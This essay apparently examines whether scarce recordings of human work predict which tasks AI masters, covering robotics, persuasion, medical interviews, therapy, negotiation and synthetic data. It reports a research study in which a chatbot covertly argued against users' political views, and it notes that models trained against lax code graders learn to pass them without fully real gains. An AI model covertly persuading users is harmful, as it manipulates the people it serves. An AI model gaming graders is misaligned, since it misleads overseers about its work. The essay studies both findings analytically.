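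Google DeepMind announced its most capable robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the model as an advance in dexterity and reliability. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots running Google's models picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. Google called this a proof of concept and didn't publish the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

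How close a 96% success rate is to mastery depends on what counts as one attempt. If each attempt is one bracket, a robot filling a container with ten brackets would get them all right only about two-thirds of the time. A worker who got one bracket in 25 wrong would probably not keep the job.

The model's laboratory results vary a lot by task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reported success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox lid (up from zero with the previous model), 75% for moving a hanging mug to a table (up from 29%), and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan (up from zero). A robot that can sweep up about half the time isn't ready to replace a cleaner, but the progress since the last model is large.

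### Do robots need demonstrations at all?

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid. None of the models had been built for robots. Each model practised a task five times, then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. It could carry over only the notes and code it had written.

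Simulated contact is unreliable, as Goldberg says, so results on real robots matter more. On Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF, GPT-6.2 Astra controlled real two-armed robots through 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The new model tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt. No AI had done either on this test before, despite 143 earlier attempts at the T-shirt.

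Playground, a robot-testing company, ranks language models first and second in its index, ahead of every model designed for robots, in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). It has tracked five benchmarks since January 2025, measuring the share of tasks that the best system gets right in at least four out of five attempts. That share rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground also says that robots are still slow and that most of the real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

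Goldberg's estimate gave little reason to expect any of this. If the scarcity rule held strictly, a model trained on few robot demonstrations would be worse at controlling robots than one trained on thousands of hours of them. The language models probably drew on related records instead. Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that people tried GPT-6 Astra on robots because it had become much better at building 3D models of things like houses and car transmissions. Placing a gear correctly in a digital transmission and telling a robot arm where to put a cup both require working out positions in space.

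Another possible explanation is that OpenAI trained the model on robot data. The company has robotics staff, and one of them posted the demonstration that made Astra's skill famous. In it, the model used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody outside the company can tell how many robot recordings the model was trained on. The results are therefore strong evidence that a general model can control robots well, but only moderate evidence that it can do so without demonstrations.

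The language models' weakness is consistent with the studies of human video. On HandsOn, a simulated test of multi-fingered hands, GPT-6 succeeded 5.2% of the time, compared with 30.6% for Ma and colleagues' model, which had trained on thousands of hours of human hand movements. GPT-6 seems to have controlled the hand with a command that moves it as a whole, which would be a serious handicap, and it is older than the model that doubled the Ember-0 score. Even so, recordings seem to matter most for controlling the fingers and least for deciding where the arm should go.

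*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), from the data company Toloka, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time on a test of picking out the right object when it controlled the arm directly from camera images. A conventional control program succeeded 30% of the time. When Astra could only choose from a menu of ready-made movements with written descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test. So the model was doing more than supplying a plan for conventional software to carry out. Each attempt cost about $5, which would be too expensive for most factory work.

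### The case for engineering

Many roboticists doubt that data is the main problem. In May 2025, leading researchers debated whether data will solve robotics at a conference in Atlanta. *Data will solve robotics and automation: True or false?* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2025) presents the arguments. One side expects large models trained on demonstrations to do for robots what they did for language. The other thinks robots will keep needing explicit models of physics and geometry. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* quotes the view that the field will probably need both, and that it may take decades.

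Goldberg's data gap has become a slogan for people who want more data, and he agrees that learning from data will win in the end. But he thinks the fastest way to get the data is to use conventional engineering to build robots that are good enough to sell, and then record them at work. Such a robot might calculate the joint angles that put its hand in a given place, while a purely learned one would have to pick this up from examples. Ambi's sorting machines combine conventional engineering with learning. They still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person steps in, but customers find them useful.

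Factories are even stronger evidence that engineering can make up for a lack of recorded demonstrations. Robots have welded and painted cars for decades without learning from such recordings. Engineers programmed the movements and arranged the factory so that every car body arrived in the same position, which is the first of Autor's two routes around Polanyi's paradox. Welding was therefore automated early, although the scarcity rule would have put it late. A forecaster should apply the rule only to physical work in places that can't be rearranged to suit a robot, such as the cupboard under a customer's sink.

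Better engineering can also get more out of existing recordings. Robots that learn from teleoperation tend to be slow, because operators move cautiously and the model copies their pace. Ma and colleagues' robot took about 82 seconds to tidy a table. When they trained it on sped-up versions of the same demonstrations, it finished in 40 seconds and still succeeded in 90% of attempts. Skipping steps to reach that speed cut the success rate to 50%.

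Hardware also limits physical work. In September 2025 Goldberg told The Robot Report that the main obstacle was dexterity, and that no robot could pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb. He concluded that the trades were "very safe" and that humanoid butlers and surgeons were more than ten years away. His claim about dexterity soon looked dated, since robots were handling syringes and eggs a little over a year later. His view of the trades may hold up better, because a plumber also has to crawl into awkward spaces, work with wet hands and notice when the real problem is in another room.

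Researchers can often tell whether hardware or data is holding a robot back by having a person operate it remotely. If the person completes the task, the robot's arms and fingers are capable of it. In Zheng and colleagues' five tasks, for example, the remaining failures come mostly from the model. The same check would work for plumbing. An experienced plumber could try to replace a corroded valve by controlling a robot remotely. If the plumber succeeded, film and recorded hand movements might eventually teach a model to do it. If the plumber failed, the robot would need a better hand before film could help.

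## Does work done in private conversation lag behind?

Robots struggle with plumbing partly because their hands are limited, so physical work can't show how much missing recordings matter. Conversation is a better test because it doesn't require a body. Doctors, therapists, negotiators and managers record few of their conversations and publish even fewer. If the scarcity rule is right, AI should master their work late.

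### Persuading strangers

The prediction has failed most clearly for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then spent about 14 minutes in a text chat with a person or an AI model that tried to change their mind, without being told which it was. Afterwards they rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared them with people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

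To find good human persuaders, the researchers ran a tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept roughly the top tenth. They also hired canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and each did about eight hours of paid research. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old chats.

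| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive mostly because it wrote more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between groups. False claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones.

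This helps explain the AI's advantage, but the scarcity rule still fails. Even the slowed-down AI matched debaters who had practised for hours against the system that beat them, and matching them is enough to count as mastery.

The fourth experiment used real money. Canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children competed with an AI to persuade people to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

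Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The setting favoured the AI because everyone had to type, nobody could paste in a prepared answer, and the people talking were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, as might anyone whose audience already trusts them.

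### Persuasion in ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday life. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 people spent four weeks getting to know it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it found an opening in a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of those groups had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

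The eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, those shifts amount to roughly 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Being in the group increased a person's chance of getting at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on people who got an argument because they were in the group. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open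 conversation. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

This result doesn't show that AI fails at persuasion. The experiment had no human comparison, and a person who had to slip basic income into chats about holiday plans without anyone noticing would probably do badly too. The two experiments are reasonably consistent. AI is very good at conversations that people have agreed to have, but much of a canvasser's or lobbyist's job is getting people to agree to one.

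### Medical interviews and simulated patients

Doctors learn a great deal by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and interview matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. These interviews are confidential, so the scarcity rule predicts that AI would be slow to learn how to conduct them.

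Google did get recordings. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024) describe training AMIE, the company's medical chatbot, partly on 98,919 transcripts of American clinic visits licensed from a research organisation. They found that the transcripts covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit, and were full of slang, interruptions and references to things the text didn't capture. If a doctor presses on a patient's stomach and asks "Does it hurt here?", the transcript doesn't show where.

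So the team had AMIE make up the missing conversations. For each condition, software collected web passages about who gets it, its symptoms and its treatment, and AMIE used them to create an imaginary patient. AMIE then played the patient, the doctor and a moderator who decided when to end the conversation. It also played a critic who knew the right diagnosis and told the doctor how to improve, and the doctor tried again. The improved conversations became training data for the next version of AMIE. Each round had four conversations for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 rarer ones, 11,686 in all.

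The team tested AMIE against 20 primary care doctors on 149 cases in which actors played the patients and everyone communicated by typing. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 criteria, and the actors rated it higher on 24 of 26. When AMIE diagnosed patients from the doctors' interviews instead of its own, it was about equally accurate. This suggests that AMIE was no better than the doctors at interviewing and that its lead came from interpreting the answers, which depends much more on codified knowledge than interviewing does.

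AMIE trained on real and simulated conversations together, so the study doesn't show how much the real ones helped. A later version makes them look less necessary. For *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) used Google's general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without extra medical training. They gave it detailed instructions for each phase of an interview and refined those instructions with advice from clinicians and practice on simulated patients. Outsiders can't tell how many medical conversations were in Gemini's general training data, but this version didn't need a special collection of recordings.

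### AMIE with real patients

Brodeur and colleagues tested this version at a Boston clinic. A hundred patients typed to AMIE before an urgent appointment, and 98 then saw a clinician. Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the patients' records for the final diagnosis. AMIE had listed it as a possibility for 90% of patients, in its top three for 75% and first for 56%. Evaluators who didn't know which plans were AMIE's found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the treatment plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

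The clinicians could examine their patients and read their medical records. They also received the transcript of AMIE's interview, although they didn't always read it. AMIE had only what the patient typed. The study was also easier than ordinary practice because it excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and emergencies, and a physician watched every chat. The supervisors never had to stop a chat. The researchers reported in March that supervisors added or corrected something on three occasions. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), written after *The Lancet* published the study in October, reports that they did so in as many as six chats. In one chat, AMIE had said that a past operation was still to come.

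Real patients also trusted AMIE less than actors had in earlier tests. Fewer than half of the patients thought it would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. Actors don't share their own medical secrets, so tests with actors probably make it look easier to win a patient's trust than it is.

AMIE may also have benefited from typed conversation. In Nagda, Lee and colleagues' *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), a version that could see and speak was tested against ten doctors on 100 acted cases. Evaluators rated it as good as the doctors or better at interviewing, diagnosis, treatment planning and observing physical signs. But the actors preferred the doctors for rapport, even though the doctors had to keep their cameras off. In the 2024 study, where doctors had to type, the actors preferred AMIE on almost everything.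 The cases and models differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the persuasion results, where the AI's lead depended on how fast it could write.

A chatbot that hasn't been told to interview people can do much worse. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a randomised study by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public. The models identified the right condition 94.9% of the time when given a written scenario, but people using the same models identified it less than 34.5% of the time. Much of the difficulty seems to be getting the relevant facts from people who don't know which facts are relevant.

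Written instructions can improve AI's performance at this kind of work without any new demonstrations. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomly gave people either a plain chatbot or one with instructions to gather the patient's history, explain what to expect and draw up questions for the doctor. Both used the same model. Among the 802 adults analyzed, 73.8% of those with the instructed version felt prepared for their appointment afterwards, compared with 57.0% of the others. The study didn't compare either chatbot with a nurse or doctor, so it doesn't show whether AI has mastered this work.

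Google and the healthcare company Included Health are running a larger test, a nationwide randomised trial that compares AI with standard care for real patients (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*). It was still under way when Google published its video results in August. Until its results are out, the best evidence that AI can interview patients as well as doctors do comes from tests with actors and at one clinic.

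### Therapy

Therapy is harder to judge because most trials don't compare chatbots with therapists. Many of these chatbots use cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. A review of 14 studies, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, found that they consistently reduced symptoms of depression in the short term, but results for anxiety were mixed. In one early trial, depression improved more in students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks than in students who only received information, a moderate effect of about 0.44 standard deviations.

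Newer trials often compare one chatbot with another. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a two-week trial with 160 people that compared a generative AI version of Woebot with one that followed fixed rules. Trials like these can show whether a chatbot helps and which kind helps more, but not whether it does as well as a competent therapist.

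*Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline* (Chen, Lam and colleagues, 2025) did include a human comparison, but it was a pilot trial, and a call to a nurse is not a course of therapy. Evidence that AI has mastered therapy is therefore missing, but that doesn't show that AI does therapy badly.

Even a good result would be only weak evidence against the scarcity rule, because cognitive behavioural therapy is unusually well codified. It has manuals, worksheets and a fixed order of exercises, which is why a rule-based chatbot could deliver some of it. A therapist who spends two years working out why a patient keeps sabotaging their friendships has much less of a script to follow, and trials that last a few weeks can't test whether AI can do that work.

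### Negotiation

Recent negotiation tournaments have mostly had AI agents bargain with each other. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an MIT competition in which people wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated on their own. One entrant told an agent to be nice in all circumstances and to thank the other side for its help. Such tournaments can show which instructions work best against other agents, but not whether an agent would get a better deal than a human professional.

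*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) is more useful for the scarcity rule because it shows how practice can go wrong. One agent learned by reinforcement learning in negotiations with no rivals. When other agents competed with it for a limited number of customers, it made far fewer deals. A version that had practised against rivals avoided this problem but failed because some of the numbers it received in the tournament didn't match those it had seen in training.

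A person who rehearsed asking for a raise but never imagined that the employer had another candidate could fail in much the same way. Practice can make up for missing recordings only if it resembles the real work, so whoever designs the practice has to know what the real work is like. We again lack the right test for negotiation with people, so an AI might already be better than most of us at asking for a raise without our knowing it.

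### Why short conversations may be an easy case

The scarcity rule seems to have been badly wrong about persuasion and too pessimistic about medical interviews. One explanation is that it was applied to the wrong recordings. Canvassers' conversations are rarely public, but other kinds of conversation are widely available. Novels, plays and film scripts contain thousands of arguments, confessions and reconciliations, and published interviews show how one person draws out another. On internet forums, strangers try to change each other's minds every day. Medical textbooks include sample interviews, and advice columns print replies to people who describe their troubles in their own words.

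Records of text chats, such as those in customer support, are also nearly complete, while a film of a plumber captures less of the work. A transcript of a spoken conversation loses tone and facial expression, and the doctors in the video study kept their lead in rapport.

The topics also helped the model, because arguments about British policy depend on public facts, and a model trained on a large part of the internet can draw on more of them than a debater with eight hours of research. Persuading a board of directors to close a factory would depend much more on facts that aren't public.

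This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. A researcher could train two models on the same text, except with the dialogue removed for one of them, and compare how well they persuade or interview people. If the model trained without dialogue did nearly as well, general knowledge would be the better explanation.

### Conversational skill and private context

A good professional brings both skill and private context to a conversation. Conversational skill is the ability to ask, listen, explain and persuade, and it carries over from one person to the next. Private context is knowledge of a particular client, patient or firm that isn't in any public record. For example, someone negotiating a salary needs the skill to name a figure and then stop talking. They also benefit from knowing that a colleague resigned last week and that the manager is desperate not to lose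 anyone else.

More recordings would improve a model's skill without giving it the context of a particular conversation. A model trained on a million salary negotiations at other companies would still lack information about last week's resignation unless someone told it or it had access to the company's messages. A human consultant lacks the same context on the first day of a job, so this weakness isn't unique to AI, although people may pick up the context more easily.

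In the Boston study, AMIE interviewed patients competently and its diagnoses were about as good as the clinicians', but its plans were less practical and less cost-effective. Brodeur and colleagues think this is partly because it didn't have the patients' medical records or examination results, so it had to allow for more possibilities and suggest more tests. If they are right, giving AMIE the records would help more than training it on another 100,000 interviews. Hospitals would have to agree, but sharing one patient's file with a tool treating that patient is a smaller request than releasing thousands of files for training.

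Some context is harder to hand over because nobody has written it down. An experienced manager may know that two department heads haven't trusted each other since a failed project, and that a plan will fail if either of them hears about it from the other. An AI could learn this only by being around long enough or by asking someone willing to explain.

### Management and other long relationships

Management combines all of these difficulties, and none of the experiments above tested it. A manager's work may take months to show results, and those results depend on trust, office politics and promises that people remember. People use Claude for little management work, as the usage figures showed, but that could be because a chatbot has no authority over anyone or doesn't know the team.

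*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* is the closest medical test. It studied AMIE, a conversational medical AI, over several visits, and specialists judged its reasoning about treatment no worse than that of 21 primary care doctors across 100 cases played by actors. The study tests whether AI can keep track of a case as it changes, but not what happens when a real patient has stopped taking the pills and is embarrassed to admit it.

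Velez and colleagues followed real users for longer, with four weeks of ordinary use before the eight weeks of hidden argument. Average trust in their chatbot rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over the first four weeks. The weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the chatbot's influence. People who had trusted it from the start changed their views somewhat more than those who hadn't, but the difference could easily be chance. Twelve weeks with a chatbot that mostly answers questions is a poor substitute for a year under a manager, so this is weak evidence that AI can't build influence over time.

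A proper test would randomly assign similar teams to an AI or human manager for a year, give both kinds of manager the same access to files and meetings, and compare the teams' output and how many people quit. Without such a test, a forecaster shouldn't put management at the bottom of the mastery ranking just because nobody has shown AI doing it well. That would count a missing test as a failure, and because management is also poorly recorded, it would make the scarcity rule look more accurate than it is.

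## Can practice and synthetic data replace recordings?

AI companies can train a model on a task without recordings of people doing it. The model can practise the task or learn from synthetic data, which a model or a simulation produces. If these methods worked for every job, the scarcity rule would fail, because a task with no recordings would be no harder to master than one with millions. They clearly work for some tasks, so a forecaster needs to know which ones.

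### Self-play

The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. Two copies of the program, given only the rules of chess, played each other, at first almost at random. Before each move, the program looked ahead through hundreds of possible continuations and usually found a better move than its neural network had suggested. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the better move immediately and to predict who would win, and the improved network played the next batch of games. After nine hours and 44 million games, AlphaZero played a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

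Trial and error normally stalls when the learner never succeeds. Self-play avoids this because the two sides are equally good, so even a beginner wins some games. It needs rules that a computer can apply, a clear winner, and an opponent whose role a copy of the program can play. Few jobs meet all three conditions. Two copies of a chatbot could rehearse salary negotiations, but the one playing the employer would draw only on what the model had already learned about employers.

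### Practice against a verifier

A model can practise without an opponent if software can check its answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained this way. The company gave a pretrained model problems, such as maths questions, whose answers a program could check, and supplied no worked solutions at this stage. The model's score on the AIME, a hard American maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

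The "Zero" in R1-Zero's name is a little misleading, because practice replaced expert demonstrations in one stage of training but still relied on those in the stage before. Pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens, and text on that scale includes many worked maths problems. AlphaZero started from random moves, while R1-Zero could already solve about one AIME problem in six before reinforcement learning. People also wrote the practice problems and their answers. DeepSeek found R1-Zero's solutions hard to read, partly because they switched between languages, so it trained R1, its model for general use, on several thousand readable examples before reinforcement learning.

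Learning a task through practice takes more than a way to check the result. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks why AI had been so much slower to learn to use ordinary software than to learn coding, even though it's easy to check whether an online order went through. He thinks one reason is that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. They can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code project with a feature missing, but they can't have all those agents try the same checkout on Amazon, because the company would detect the bots and block them.

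Developers can build replicas of Gmail or Slack and let agents practise on them. When Patel wrote, building them took a lot of labour, and he expected fast progress once AI could write good replicas itself. GPT-6 Astra's higher score on computer use a few months later fits his prediction, though OpenAI may have achieved it another way.

Some tasks can't be repeated for practice. A court case can take years and happens once, so nobody can rerun it a thousand times to find out which argument won.

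Practice also goes wrong when the verifier accepts bad work. Reed cites a finding that, on the coding test SWE-Bench, the software projects' maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. A model that trains against such a grader will get better at passing it, but only part of the improvement will be real. Automatic graders for legal advice or marketing plans would probably be worse, since coding is supposed to be the easy case.

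### A proof nobody had recorded

Mathematics has the strictest verifiers, and the most impressive example of AI doing something nobody had demonstrated comes from that field. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

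Nobody had proved the Riemann Hypothesis before, so Claude can't have learned the proof from a recording. The closest thing to a recording was Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a different proof, written without AI. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Masullo had shown his work to other mathematicians months earlier. It became public only on the day of Alpöge's announcement, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

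Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly, and several independent programs checked the proof. Two of those programs have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

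A verifier like this can reject any number of wrong ideas without a person reading them. It can also accept an argument that people don't yet understand. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein reports that the proof passed his own checks and describes a 265-page draft he has written with AI help to explain it to mathematicians. The draft still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

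But the proof also relies on an enormous written record. In a letter that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that an "astounding amount of mathematics" went into it and that the argument descends from one by the mathematician Stepanov about a related problem. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta Magazine* that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In an earlier attempt, which Anthropic reported in August, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but drew on decades of research to raise the proven minimum share of the function's zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%.

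Claude also had expert guidance from Alpöge, who found two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards the right full-scale version. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. Such guidance isn't always necessary, since OpenAI released hundreds of results in October and its models had produced most of them from a single prompt each.

The proof refutes the strictest form of the scarcity rule, in which a model can master only what somebody has recorded. We can't tell from it whether the written record or the verifier contributed more, because mathematics has both. To separate their effects, developers could give one model Lean and only a small part of the mathematical literature, give another the whole literature and no Lean, and compare what each could prove.

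Williams also raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond maths and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would make sense if verifiers matter a lot, because you only find out whether a wedding plan works on the day, and you get one attempt.

### When models learn from their own writing

Without a verifier, a developer can still have a model write examples of a task and train the next model on them. This risks model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output represent the original data less and less accurately. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe how rare cases disappear first and the output later narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data.

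Rare cases disappear first because a finite set of records can easily miss them. Suppose one boiler repair in 10,000 involves a cracked heat exchanger, and a model writes 10,000 repair records. Even if the model has learned the frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of its records will include that fault. A new model trained only on those records would have no examples of the fault, so it couldn't pass it on. If each new model is trained only on the previous one's records, a case that starts with probability q has a 1 − q chance of eventually vanishing, or 99.99% for the heat exchanger.

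Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model with 125 million parameters on encyclopedia text, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on the replacement, and so on. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose from 20 to 28 (lower is better). When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance got only slightly worse.

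Developers rarely throw away their old data, so a fairer test keeps it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data at each generation with adding to it. They worked out the effect exactly for a linear model, which is about the simplest kind of statistical model. If c is the error of the first model, trained on real data alone, the error after n generations is:

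- **old data replaced:** c × n
- **old data kept:** c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data. Its random errors therefore move the model only 1/n as far, which becomes 1/n² when squared. The researchers also considered a developer who discards all the real data but generates a larger synthetic set each time. The terms then shrink only like 1/n, so the error keeps growing, though slowly.

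| Generation | Old data replaced | Replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

(The numbers are multiples of c.)

Small language models behaved in much the same way. When the researchers kept all the data, later generations did as well as the first or slightly better. However, the "real" data in this test were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence of how well AI text can stand in for human text. With photographs of faces, keeping the originals in the mixture greatly slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. Less common details, such as glasses and accessories, were the first to disappear from the generated faces.

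Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) points out that under the keep-everything approach, the real share shrinks towards zero but the error stays bounded. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates a limit on synthetic data below which a model can eventually avoid collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that the share of real data has to stay high enough. The most pessimistic result is a proof cited in *Context Collapse* (2026) that synthetic data can halt a model's progress even when it makes up only 0.1% of the total.

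These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "avoiding collapse" can mean two things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that the error stops growing, while the 0.1% result is about whether the error keeps falling as developers add data. The table suggests that both can be true. Synthetic data does limited harm in the linear model, but even in the last column, no later generation beats the model trained on real data alone.

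Synthetic data can't replace missing recordings of a skill if the model that generates the data lacks that skill. For example, if a model has never learned to fix boilers, training a new model on what it writes about boilers won't teach the new model to fix them.

Model-written examples are useful when something adds information that the learner lacks. The model writing them might have a reference text, more time to think, or a critic with access to the right answer, as AMIE had when it practised on simulated patients. A verifier can also discard the failures. AlphaZero trained only on its own games without collapsing, because the rules of chess determined who won each one.

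Patel describes on-policy self-distillation, a method that needs no verifier. A model works on a real problem for a long time and builds up context. Training then pushes the original model to make the same predictions without that context. The extra information comes from the session, so the method works only if the model could learn the right lessons during it.

### Simulated worlds and real robots

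A simulator can give a robot thousands of identical attempts at a task and check each one. Simulation works best for teaching robots to move around. In 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich reported that a four-legged robot had completed an hour-long hike in the Alps after learning to walk in simulation. Developers typically vary the friction, the terrain and the robot's weight at random during training, so that real conditions fall within the range the robot has practised. Walking suits this approach because a robot can put its foot down a centimetre out of place and carry on.

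Robot hands are harder to train in simulation. In 2019 OpenAI trained one to handle a Rubik's cube, using the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated practice. Conventional software worked out which faces to turn, so the training only had to cover handling the cube. The real hand solved the cube 60% of the time when the scramble needed 15 turns to undo, but only 20% of the time for the hardest scrambles, when it usually dropped the cube or got stuck.

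Simulation doesn't seem to have closed this gap by 2026. NVIDIA makes simulation software for robots, yet it trained its shirt-folding robot on film of human hands. That is only suggestive, since the company may have wanted to test whether training on film works. A simulator would struggle with a plumber's work because a robot rehearsing how to loosen a corroded valve needs a simulated valve that sticks and gives way like a real one. Someone has to measure real valves to learn how much force corroded threads take and how much that varies. Simulation can reduce the number of recordings a robot needs for this kind of work, but not to zero.

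Generated video has a similar limitation. A video model can show the same repair in a hundred kitchens, which should help supply the variety that robot data lacks. But it has learned from existing video, so it can only guess at a repair that nobody has filmed. Real video did little for GigaAI's robot until the researchers added estimated hand movements. Generated video would presumably need the same treatment, and any mistake in how the generated fingers move would end up in the robot's training data.

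### What a simulator can't contain

Reed objects to the poor physics in simulations, but he also argues that some of the information a model would need doesn't exist yet. Customers reveal what they want by choosing between products, so until a product is on sale there is no data about how well it will sell, and a simulator can't include that data. He credits the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring together knowledge that no central planner could collect.

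Reed's example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy before each game, and within about five minutes the plan is useless because the other players do something he hadn't expected. He thinks an AI that had improved itself inside a data centre would have much the same experience outside it.

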